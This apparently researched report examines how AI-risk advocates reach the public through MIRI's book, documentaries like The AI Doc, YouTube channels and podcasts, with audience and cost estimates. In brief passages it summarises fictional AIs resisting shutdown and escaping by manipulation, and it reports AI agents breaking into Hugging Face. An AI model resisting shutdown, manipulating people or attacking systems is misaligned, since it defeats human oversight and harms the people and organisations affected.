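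### Launching *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) calls for an international treaty against further AI progress, with inspectors to check large collections of AI chips and military strikes as a last resort against countries that refuse. MIRI worked on the book for about eighteen months, mostly out of public view. Little, Brown published it in the United States on 16 September 2025.

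In his forum post *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described the book as short, at about 60,000 words, and written for a broad audience. He thought that many people were already alarmed about AI but afraid of sounding alarmist, and that they would feel able to speak openly if enough public figures did. The book is therefore partly an attempt to change what people are willing to say, which could work even on people who never read it.

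The title states the book's whole argument in six words, and journalists have to repeat it whenever they mention the book. The title also puts some people off. In a *Book Review* from November 2026, Jeremy Williams, who writes about the environment, called it hyperbolic and said he had not planned to read the book. The authors expected this reaction and wrote in the book, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Forum members complained more about the cover, which one mistook for that of a self-published book. Another replied that bestselling warnings by Bill Gates and Madeleine Albright also had plain lettering and no picture.

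Soares asked supporters to order copies months in advance. Early orders help determine how many copies a publisher prints, and therefore how prominently shops display the book. They also all count as first-week sales. The publisher had told him that 10,000 early orders would give the book a good chance of making the bestseller list and that 20,000 "would be a big deal". An unofficial count late that summer was about 5,000. One forum reader asked why anyone who believed the danger was so urgent would wait four months to publish. A MIRI employee answered that this was about as fast as a large publisher could go, and that a self-published book would have found far fewer readers.

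MIRI collected endorsements for the book from people outside the AI safety field, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and several former national security officials. Some came through luck and friendship, such as Bernanke's, which came through a supporter whose childhood friend's father, also an economist, knew him. Critics on the forum said that endorsements are weak evidence because nobody publishes the refusals. MIRI staff replied that they had sent the book to fairly few people, mostly without knowing the recipients' views on AI, and had received hardly any negative answers, though some people never replied.

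The endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are good evidence that serious people were willing to be publicly associated with a book of that title, which was one of Soares's aims, but poor evidence that they agreed with it. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, calling the book a "thought-provoking scenario" that helps bring out important risks. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommends it for understanding the basic case. Neither says that extinction is nearly certain. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, also praised the book, although he had written in 2023 that he did not think AI could cause human extinction.

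### What a bestseller ranking shows

On the *New York Times* bestseller lists dated 5 October 2025, MIRI's book was seventh for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. The Bestseller Observatory's *Best Sellers* (2025), which reproduces the hardcover list, shows Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, a book about phones and childhood, one place higher. Haidt's book was in its 78th week on the list and MIRI's was in its first. Books with similar ranks in one week can have very different numbers of readers over a year.

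The *Times* does not publish the number of copies behind a ranking. Publishers Weekly (2025) compiles its own list through Circana BookScan, using data from shops, wholesalers and distributors. The list carried by WTOP ranked the book thirteenth in hardcover nonfiction. The book faced more competition on that list because it includes cookbooks and self-help, which the *Times* ranks separately.

The number of copies sold in the first week is not public, but Publishers Weekly reports that the book in 25th place on the following week's list sold 3,694. If sales at the lower end of the list were similar a week earlier, the MIRI book, in thirteenth place, probably sold at least several thousand printed copies, and possibly many more. E-books and audiobooks would add to the total, which neither MIRI nor the publisher seems to have announced.

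Advance orders make a first-week ranking even harder to interpret. A book that 10,000 committed supporters order in advance can reach the list and then nearly stop selling, while one that sells 1,000 copies a week for a year, or 52,000 in total, might never appear. The ranking therefore measures how many people bought the book at the same time, which a well-organised community can arrange.

Bulk orders also make sales a less reliable sign of public interest. When shops report them, the *Times* prints a dagger beside the title. It did this in 2022 for *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, whose ideas have many of the same supporters. A member of that launch campaign said that some bulk orders were for events and university reading groups, that they made up a minority of sales, and that they had encouraged the publisher to print enough copies. None of that is dishonest,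 but a copy ordered for a reading group is not evidence that a stranger wanted to read it. MIRI suggested that supporters buy a few copies as Christmas gifts, and offered to provide copies to reading groups.

A place on the bestseller list still has practical value, however the book earned it. Shops stock more copies of bestsellers, producers invite their authors onto programmes, and "New York Times bestseller" is a useful phrase when asking a legislator's office for a meeting.

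### Reviews and replies

Reviewers disagreed sharply. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times* of London, found the book compelling and disturbing and hoped its authors were wrong. David Shariatmadari wrote in *The Guardian* that it was "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that the authors were sincere but had no scientific case. The *New Statesman* published an article calling it "not a serious book", though the British publisher now advertises it as a *New Statesman* book of the year.

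Several reviewers enjoyed the book but were not persuaded by it. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called it extremely readable but its argument fatally flawed, and Ian Leslie of *The Observer* found it fun but was not convinced that superintelligence was near or would probably kill everyone. Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* that the scenarios seemed too bizarre to be true, but that he could not be sure. Leaving a doubtful reader like Levy unsure is a partial success for a campaign that wants people to take the danger seriously.

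The most damaging criticism came from people who also worry about AI. In *Asterisk*, Collier wrote that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hardly engages with what researchers have learned since the original arguments of 2005 to 2008. Her main example is fast takeoff, a sudden jump in AI capabilities that most researchers in the field doubt will happen. In a fast takeoff, studying today's systems would not help much and humanity would get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe, whereas gradual progress would let researchers learn from mistakes made with weaker systems. Collier says the book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction, although Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty depends on it. She advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, because they at least contain the real argument.

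Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagreed because, without assuming fast takeoff, she sees no way to be certain that every attempt at safety will fail. A MIRI employee added that the kind of AI had never been central to the argument. The employee argued that any system powerful enough to do what people most want from it would be very hard to make safe, and that growing such systems by training them makes the problem worse. The employee also said that the book and its online supplement already answered Collier's point about human writing.

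Alexander recommends the book to ordinary readers but found a similar gap. Sable becomes dangerous through a new technique that lets it think much better on more chips, and he suspects the authors invented the technique to make their story work. He says that if they expect something like it, they should have spent more time defending it. An omission noticed by two sympathetic reviewers is a stronger sign of a real weakness than a hostile review would be. A short book for beginners has to leave things out, but most of its intended readers have never heard of fast takeoff, so they are the least likely to notice the missing explanation and may come away more certain than the argument allows.

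That choice also limits whom the book can persuade. Forum members who work on AI risk predicted that it would convince hardly anyone who already had detailed objections, including many senior AI researchers. A MIRI employee said that some such readers had found it compelling but not wholly convincing and did not want to say so publicly.

### What MIRI says the book achieved

Three months after publication, MIRI (2025) called the launch a success and listed admirers as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In its longer account, MIRI said mainstream reporting on AI companies now routinely mentions the possibility of superintelligence escaping control, and its conversations with policymakers had become more productive, but it was too early to be confident about the book's effect. These reports are plausible and come from people in a position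 to know, but they appeared in a fundraising appeal, and coverage was growing for other reasons too.

MIRI had no systematic way to measure which messages and arguments work, and said in the same appeal that it needed to hire someone to do this. When a forum member asked which of its projects had succeeded and how it could tell, an employee replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk" but offered no measure. There is little direct evidence about whether the book changed readers' minds, apart from a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about it.

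According to MIRI, the book cost far more to produce and promote than it has earned, and its authors had not expected to make any money from it. MIRI does not say how much the book lost, but its total spending in 2025 was about $7.1 million. The loss suggests that a similar launch needs a donor willing to pay for public attention. An organisation without such a donor could write an essay instead, since *AI 2027* reached the vice-president without a publisher.

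Donations rose afterwards, but the increase does not clearly reflect public enthusiasm. MIRI aimed to raise $6 million in December 2025. About 350 people and institutions gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant added $1.6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 195 of the donors were new and gave 38% of the money raised from individuals. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has long funded AI safety work, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI does not say that the book prompted either gift. The 195 new donors are the best sign that the campaign found new supporters, but they are a tiny fraction of the people who bought the book or watched an interview about it.

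Some readers may matter more than their number suggests. MIRI (2025) noted that the film director Kathryn Bigelow, who had just made a thriller about a nuclear missile attack, was reading the book. A film could bring a book about AI to a much larger audience, as *The Day After* did for Schell's book about nuclear war.

### Rival essays and newer books

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a serious alternative in a long essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think hospitals, courts and companies will adopt AI at a similar pace, however quickly laboratories improve it, because mistakes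 there can do a lot of damage and the law often requires caution.

They also dispute the remedy, arguing that a treaty restricting AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power, so that one failure could affect everyone. They would rather use better computer security and ordinary safety engineering to help society withstand accidents and attacks. MIRI's supporters can answer that this works only if AI stays weak enough for people to recover from its mistakes. The policy disagreement therefore depends on the same question about gradual progress that divides Yudkowsky from Collier.

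*The New Yorker* discussed the Princeton essay and "AI 2027" in a single article. Later in 2025 the two groups of authors wrote a joint essay for *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would mostly behave like an ordinary technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that a system with that ability would not be ordinary at all if it came soon. Explaining the dispute this way probably helps undecided readers more than another attack on either side, because it shows which developments would favour each view.

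The MIRI book had a blunter rival in *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who think both the promises and the warnings about superintelligence are hype. The *New York Times* reviewed the two books together, so readers of the review learned that experts disagree about whether superintelligence is a real concern, which makes it harder to warn them about it.

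Authors are also trying to reach audiences that MIRI does not. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, published *Red Heart*, a thriller about a Chinese AI project, in late 2025. The most notable new nonfiction book of 2026 is *Obsolete*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely. It asks whether AI is a bubble or humanity's last invention, and rejects the idea that people must choose between worrying about existing harms and worrying about extinction. The subtitle, *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It*, begins with money and jobs. One of the book's two publishers shares a name with *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine that held an online event for it. The book can therefore reach readers who distrust technology companies and might equally distrust a warning from people who once hoped to build superintelligence.

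## Making films and documentaries

Most people see a film in which an AI turns on its makers long before a campaigner warns them about the real risk. A film about the real risk therefore reaches viewers who already have a picture of it. People in the AI safety field disagree about whether that picture helps.

### What audiences bring from fiction

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it. Skynet, the military AI in *The Terminator* (1984), starts a nuclear war for a similar reason and hunts the survivors with robots. The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) have already defeated humanity, and farm people for energy while keeping them quiet in a simulated world. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot called Ava charms a young programmer into helping it escape from a research compound.

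Each of these stories contains part of the real warning. HAL and Skynet resist being switched off, and Ava escapes by persuasion rather than force. Other parts are misleading. The machines in *The Matrix* need people, whereas the worry about superintelligence is that it would have no use for them. A thriller also needs a contest, so its heroes get time to fight back, but the people who warn about superintelligence expect a more one-sided conflict.

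Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, draws on Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who examined 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. They argue that even inaccurate portrayals of AI matter, because they create a "backdrop of assumptions and expectations" against which people judge the real technology. Baker thinks films about AI can serve as warnings, but also cites Nick Bostrom's caution that people misunderstand superintelligence when they imagine it as a kind of person.

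There is little research on viewers. In a survey that Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published in 2018, Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people who already dislike such weapons may remember or choose different films. Evidence on how films affect belief in the danger is mixed. Admitting the resemblance to Hollywood seemed to help in Engagious' dial tests, whereas *The Day After Tomorrow* made climate change seem more remote to its Norwich audience. Settling the question would require showing *Ex Machina* to one randomly chosen group and an unrelated film to another, then giving both the same warning about extinction. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

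### Short films made as warnings

*Slaughterbots* (2017) is the best-known film by people in the field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks, made it with Stuart Russell. The film, about eight minutes long, opens with a company chief on stage showing off a palm-sized drone. The drone recognises a face, flies at it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. News reports then show swarms of these drones killing senators and students. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says the film combines technologies that already exist.

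Campaigners showed *Slaughterbots* to diplomats at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2017, and it passed two million views online within weeks. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, objected in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that someone could build a small lethal drone. But he thought governments were unlikely to mass-produce them to kill civilians, that defences such as nets and jamming would work, and that terrorists would struggle to organise attacks on that scale. Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine that a treaty would prevent the mass production that such attacks depend on.

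The argument was useful to people deciding what to do about autonomous weapons, because it concerned specific claims that experts could check. The film's effect on policy is harder to identify. The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities in 2023 and 2024, but governments had still not agreed on a treaty, and many organisations besides the Future of Life Institute had campaigned for one. *Slaughterbots* is a poor introduction to existential risk from AI, because its drones do what their owners want.

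Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) covered topics including jobs, surveillance, weapons and superintelligence. Elon Musk, whom Paine interviewed for the film, paid to make it free to stream for a weekend that April. Much of the press coverage was about Musk's warning in the film that AI could become an "immortal dictator". A famous sponsor can get a documentary noticed, but journalists may then write about the sponsor.

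Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024) is a 27-minute drama about television writers who have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. They look for a way to give the human characters a fair fight, but a new colleague who knows the subject explains why that might not be possible. The film uses what audiences know from fiction to present a sceptical viewer's objections as ordinary plot problems.

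*Writing Doom* won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute and had about 507,000 views on YouTube at one count. Its cash cost was reportedly less than the prize, not counting Shepherd's own time. A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person. If the average viewer watched a third of the film:

507,000 views × 27 minutes × ⅓ ≈ 4.6 million viewer-minutes

4.6 million viewer-minutes ÷ $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

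The one-third is a guess, and including a fair wage for Shepherd would lower the result. Even so, few feature films could come close to it, because they cost millions of dollars.

### *The AI Doc* and its interviews

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is the field's largest attempt to reach cinema audiences. Charlie Tyrell directed it with Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for the documentary *Navalny*, and some of the team behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once* produced it. Roher recalls in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) that he refused outright when the producers approached him, and that they told him the subject was too important to turn down. The film premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026.

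Roher and his wife were expecting their first child while he was making the film, and he builds it around whether this is a good time to have one. That gives viewers a reason to care before they understand anything about AI. His team spoke to about 140 people in advance, and he interviewed more than 40 on camera, including two MIRI staff members. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took part, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Silverstein reports that Musk also declined, while Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, says Musk agreed and never turned up.

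Roher starts with the alarmed experts. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that first became known for criticising social media, says he has friends working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Another interviewee compares humanity to ants in the path of a new road. Roher then moves to the optimists, who predict personal tutors, a medical expert in every home and much longer lives. One tells him there has never been a better time to have a child. He turns to competition between countries, money and the power of a few companies only after these interviews.

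Letting both groups speak at length probably made it easier to get the company heads on camera, and viewers who distrust alarm may watch more of the film. The approach risks false balance, as in newspaper coverage of climate change, but it is more defensible here because experts on AI are divided. The labels given to the two camps can still mislead. The synopsis in The A.V. Club's *The AI Doc trailer explains how one becomes an Apocaloptimist* lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as "accelerationists" and Harris as a "doomer". All three executives had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. They differ from the so-called doomers mainly over whether to build the technology anyway, and a viewer who takes the labels literally could miss that they agree about the danger.

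### What reviewers made of it

Slashdot's *Hundreds of Theatres Show Apocalyptic-Yet-Optimistic New Movie, 'The AI Doc'* collects several reviews of the film. *Variety* found it "playful and heady". The *New York Times* found parts fascinating but thought the film covered so much that it confused more than it clarified. The *Los Angeles Times* complained that the film gets to the real complexity late, after a long stretch in which Roher seems to believe whichever group he has just met. *Mashable*'s critic compared watching it to a panic attack but expected viewers to leave feeling less helpless, which is what the research on fear appeals recommends.

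Tallerico praised Roher for starting a conversation rather than announcing a conclusion, but wanted harder questions about who would receive the promised tutors and doctors. The review also shows how easily viewers fall back on older films. It says that a *Terminator*-style rise of the machines "is no longer merely fiction" and calls for protection against "sentient technology". The argument for existential risk doesn't require an AI to be sentient or conscious, yet one Slashdot commenter rejected the whole case, believing that it assumed sentience. If a professional critic can still link the danger to sentience after a 104-minute explanation, film-makers may need to correct the idea explicitly.

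An audience member quoted on Slashdot objected to the ending, in which Roher encourages people to get involved. The viewer thought it unfair that the film begins with experts who fear for their children's lives, interviews three of the people building the technology without asking what they personally would do about it, and then leaves the burden with the audience.

### How many people saw it

A forum post titled *the ai doc is coming out march 26* reported that MIRI staff generally ranked the film with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a way to alert policymakers and the public, especially if it did well at the box office. The post asked supporters to help the film as they had helped the book.

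*The AI Doc* was not a hit in cinemas. According to the box-office site The Numbers, it opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March and took $646,020 in its first weekend. Takings fell by 61% the next weekend, and the film left cinemas after two weeks with a total of $1,271,825. About half of that came from the opening weekend, so the film did not gain a larger audience through word of mouth the way some documentaries do.

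The Numbers does not give the number of tickets. At an assumed average price of $12:

$1,271,825 ÷ $12 ≈ 106,000 admissions

An average ticket price of $10 would mean about 127,000 tickets sold, and $15 would mean about 85,000. Assuming an average of $12, a typical cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the opening weekend. Some buyers were probably people in the AI safety field who had answered the call for support.

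The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, or about 55 for every cinema ticket. A single video by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a YouTube channel about AI, has passed 10 million. But a ticket and a view are very different amounts of attention. If everyone in the cinemas stayed to the end and the average trailer view lasted two minutes:

Cinema: 106,000 people × 104 minutes ≈ 11.0 million viewer-minutes

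Trailer: 5.8 million views × 2 minutes ≈ 11.6 million viewer-minutes

The film's small cinema audience therefore spent about as much total time watching it as the trailer's much larger audience spent watching the trailer. Which audience matters more depends on the purpose. A two-minute trailer can make people aware that some experts are frightened, but it is too short for them to follow the reasons. Many of the trailer's viewers also may not have chosen to watch it, since studios commonly pay to show trailers as advertisements.

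The film's poor showing in cinemas may have had more to do with the market for documentaries than with its subject, AI. In October 2026, The A.V. Club's *You Can See Everything is making box office history* described the period as historically tough for documentaries, while reporting on one that was breaking records. Twenty years earlier, *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $24 million in the United States.

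*The AI Doc* went on sale for home viewing on 14 April, then streamed on Peacock and reached Netflix on 15 September. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of people could now see it conveniently. That figure is for potential viewers, and not all of them have access, since Netflix's *The AI Doc* page is marked as unavailable in some countries.

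Netflix doesn't seem to have published a viewing figure for *The AI Doc*, but its weekly charts set an upper limit. Netflix counts "views" by dividing the total hours people spent on a title by its running time. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) lists the ten most popular English-language films for 14 to 20 September, and Roher's film is not among them. *Shrek* was tenth, with 2.2 million views, so *The AI Doc* had at most that many in its first six days on the service. The Futon Critic shows that it missed the chart again the following week, when the tenth film had 2.5 million. The true figures could be far lower. But if the film had even 110,000 views that first week, a twentieth of *Shrek*'s total, Netflix reached more people in six days than American cinemas did in two weeks.

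### What a feature film adds

A feature film gives journalists several occasions to write about its subject, while YouTube videos seldom get national reviews. Critics reviewed *The AI Doc* at Sundance in January and again when it opened in March. Reporters returned to it in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the news. In October, Roher and Harris appeared on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), where Roher said, "I'm really scared". Nobody has measured how many people read or heard this coverage, but it probably reached far more than 106,000.

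Some of the later coverage was suspicious of the film's timing. The News International's *Netflix’s ‘The AI Doc’ sparks questions over its release timing* (2026) reported doubts about why it was arriving then. Becker (2026), in *What Are the Odds?*, on the conservative site RedState, called the film an "AI doomer doc" and noted that it arrived just as a "kill switch" bill reached the Senate. A Republican had filed the bill, so this was not simply a party dispute. Still, even a film that took three years to make can look like part of someone's campaign if it is released during a political fight.

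Film-makers also hope to show their work to people in power. Presidents have sometimes responded to thrillers not made by campaigners. In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that Reagan asked his top general whether this could really happen, learned that the problem was worse than he thought, and signed a directive on computer security fifteen months later. In 2023, President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that it gave Biden more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI that autumn, but his staff had been working on it before he saw the film.

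The *WarGames* story is the stronger of the two, because Reagan asked a specific question and officials could act on the answer. There is no comparable evidence for *The AI Doc*. A nun who commented on the Center for Humane Technology's announcement had heard Harris and others discuss the film in May at a Vatican-sponsored event in Rome. This suggests interest from an influential institution, but there seems to be no public record of screenings for legislators or their staff.

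Local groups can hold screenings too. SLUG Magazine's *The AI Doc* (2026) lists one in Utah, posted in late August, months after the film had left cinemas. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page offers a discussion guide for such events, a report on what should change and a link to join a campaign called the Human Movement. A discussion after a film lets people hear that their neighbours are worried too, which they would miss by watching a video alone on a phone. The center has not published how many people downloaded the guide, held a screening or joined.

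The campaign's requests are moderate. Its seven principles include safety testing before release, legal liability for AI companies, protection for meaningful work and internationally agreed limits on AI. Its allies include the Center for AI Safety, a children's advocacy group and a Buddhist organisation. This breadth should help it recruit viewers who care about only one of these issues. But the campaign doesn't explicitly demand a halt to superintelligence in any of its principles, so MIRI's staff were promoting a film that would lead viewers to a campaign for much weaker measures than MIRI wants.

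The only published measure of whether the film led people to act is sign-ups to the newsletter on its website, which 6,948 people had joined by 5 April, according to Slashdot. Cinemas had sold roughly 98,000 tickets by then, again assuming $12 each. If every subscriber had seen the film, about 7% of its audience would have signed up, a high rate. Some subscribers probably came from the trailer or news articles, which would make the real rate among cinema-goers lower. Joining a mailing list also takes only a few seconds and doesn't commit anyone to doing more.

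### Other films of 2026

Sceptics have their own documentary. Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which also premiered at Sundance in 2026, is on Amazon and free on a PBS YouTube channel. Its website address includes the words "not AI doc", and the site quotes a review calling it the one documentary that could "burst the 'AI' bubble". The site also offers a book club and a form for hosting screenings, so these tools don't give people who warn about extinction a special advantage.

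Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, a short documentary about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, on 12 October, three months after the attack. A film about a real incident avoids the main weakness of fiction, which is that viewers can dismiss the events as invented. Computer code is dull to watch, so the producers had to find a way to show the attack. Pozirekides (2026), in *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*, describes how they drew on a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and used AI tools to give the agents different voices. Steve Yaccino, who ran the production, said the team wanted the voices to convey how the agents had disagreed with each other and used exclamation marks and words of awe.

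Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appears in *AI Gone Wild* but was dismayed by it. In *Hugging Face CEO warns that Netflix's OpenAI hack documentary isn't accurate* (Bort, 2026), he accuses the producers of "maximum anthropomorphism" and "full doomer mode", and says he spent more than two hours trying to correct their mistakes. Delangue's business depends on people being comfortable with AI, so he has a reason to prefer a calmer film. But he has a point about the voices. AI systems learn to write from human text, so an exclamation mark in an agent's message is poor evidence of excitement. Viewers are likely to assume the excitement is real when they hear a human-sounding voice read the message.

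Dramatists have also taken an interest in the AI companies. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, which Amazon MGM began filming in 2025, is about the few days in 2023 when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman. A boardroom drama has human characters and a conflict that audiences understand, so it doesn't need to make an AI a character. But it could also leave audiences thinking that the main problem with AI is which executive is in charge.

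## Using online video and podcasts

*The AI Doc* took three years to make and left American cinemas after two weeks. An online video can be ready in weeks, usually costs far less, and stays available. People who warn about AI have reached online audiences by starting their own channels, paying established creators to cover the subject, training new creators, and appearing on other people's podcasts.

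### The field's own channels

Robert Miles is the best-known video-maker in the AI safety field. He first explained the subject on Computerphile, a British YouTube channel about computer science, and later started his own channel. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through the funding platform Manifund, asked about fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He reports in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that essentially everyone thought of Miles first, and that a few said they worked in the field partly because of his videos.

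Three other channels rely more on storytelling. Rational Animations employs a team to make animated stories and explainers. AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, retold the "AI 2027" scenario with board-game pieces in the video that has now passed 10 million views. Drew Spartz's channel, Species, has more than 300,000 subscribers. Abramovitch collected costs for these channels and for Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI. Michael Dickens then calculated each one's views per dollar as of September 2025, in a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the forum version of Abramovitch's article.

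| Channel | Main format | Cost counted | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | One long narrative video | $126,000 | 36 |
| Species | Narrated videos | $200,000 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | Long interviews | $750,000, offset by $500,000 in revenue | 23 |
| Robert Miles | Talks to camera | About $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | Animation | $4.4 million | 5 |

These costs include the time of people who worked unpaid. Rational Animations comes last because animation is expensive, and it had spent more than all the other channels in the study combined. The figures also go out of date as videos gain views. The AI in Context video had about 4.5 million views when its figure was 36 views per dollar. It now has 10 million, or about 79 per dollar, at no extra production cost. But Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours warned that the channel's later videos would probably do less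 well.

### Paying creators who already have an audience

Many new channels never find an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, got 1.8 million.

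ControlAI does not seem to have published what it paid. Spartz estimates that a sponsor typically pays $30,000 to $70,000 for a place in a video that gets a million views. At that rate, 1.8 million views would cost $54,000 to $126,000. A sponsor usually gets only a short segment for that money, so a whole episode may cost more.

The Future of Life Institute spreads its money across more creators. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects through a programme that planned to spend $100,000 a month. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the institute asks for people who already have a following and would cover AI repeatedly in their regular output. Its examples include a daily news account on TikTok and a short series about jobs on an education channel. In September 2026 the institute began to favour proposals about harmful incidents, loss of control and companies racing to replace workers.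 It had also put $250,000 into the *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which encourages storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

A sponsor benefits from viewers' trust in a creator but can't control whether the creator keeps it. Green has about 32 million subscribers across his channels, according to Fortune (2026). In summer 2026, fans noticed that he had said "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase chatbots often use, and criticised him for using AI on a script. Green apologised and said he would make fewer videos. Anyone who wants to dismiss the SciShow video can now bring up this episode, although it had nothing to do with ControlAI.

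### Training new creators

The Frame Fellowship brings people who already make videos to the San Francisco area and teaches them about AI. The first group, from January to March 2026, included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about novels. For eight weeks, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society, including automation at work as well as catastrophe. The rest could be about the subjects that had attracted their followers.

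Frame chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. They made over 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, according to *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*, by Frame's co-founder (Singh, 2026). That is about 27,000 views per piece, and the whole programme got roughly four times as many views as the one SciShow episode. The training may lead to more views later if fellows keep making videos about AI as their audiences grow. One of them, Mateus De Sousa, went from an average of 20,000 views per video to 200,000. But these are Frame's own figures, from an article that asks for applicants and donations.

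Frame can also reach audiences that the field would otherwise miss. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born fellow who talks about AI mainly in terms of work and jobs, told the Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women, with many viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora.

After the programme, 60% of the fellows got funding or contracts from groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Seismic. These groups evidently value the fellows, but it is too early to say whether many can earn a living from their audiences. The second cohort of 14 fellows arrived in September 2026 for ten weeks. *Meet the Fellows* lists former journalists from the BBC, CNN and CNBC, and several people assigned to organisations. One was to turn the Center for AI Safety's research into videos, which is closer to press office work than to being an independent creator.

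The writer Aella explained the need for a rival bootcamp, Plz Don't Kill Us, by saying she had watched "nerds try to communicate" and fail to get the concepts across. Transformer's article *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes the bootcamp's plan for achieving change as "a bit nebulous".

### From specialist podcasts to Joe Rogan

The first podcasts about AI risk were for people who might work on it. 80,000 Hours started one in 2017, and the Future of Life Institute has another. Their hosts let researchers talk for an hour or more and assumed that listeners already cared. The audiences were small by YouTube's standards. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, who runs a similar podcast called The Inside View, counted about one million total views on the Future of Life Institute's podcast playlist.

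Eliezer Yudkowsky reached beyond that audience in early 2023. In February he told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency show, that he expected AI to kill everyone. They had planned to ask him how AI would affect crypto. Long interviews with Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel followed within weeks. Patel's lasted about four hours, which gave him time to raise many objections and hear Yudkowsky's answers. Fridman had a large general audience, while Patel's was smaller but included many people who build or invest in AI.

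In 2025 the subject reached some of the most popular interview shows in the world. In July Joe Rogan, whose show had 14.5 million Spotify followers the year before, interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled. *The Diary of a CEO*, a British business podcast, interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in June and Yampolskiy in September. The title of the Yampolskiy interview was about the only five jobs that would remain in 2030, presumably because jobs would attract a larger audience than extinction. Yudkowsky went on the *New York Times*'s *Ezra Klein Show* while promoting his book. In April 2026 Sam Harris interviewed Tristan Harris on *Making Sense*. According to Shortform's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), they discussed lost jobs and manipulative AI companions as well as the dangers of the technology itself, and ended with the need for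 a "human movement".

Podcasts seldom publish how many people heard a particular episode, and a follower may skip it. YouTube counts views, but most viewers leave early. Trazzi's own most popular podcasts held people for 12% of their length on average. If a million people start a two-hour interview and watch that much:

1,000,000 views × 120 minutes × 12% = 14.4 million viewer-minutes

That is more than *The AI Doc* got in American cinemas, and the guest pays for little except travel. Audio listeners may stay longer, since they can drive or cook at the same time. Nathan Labenz, who hosts Cognitive Revolution, told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from audio.

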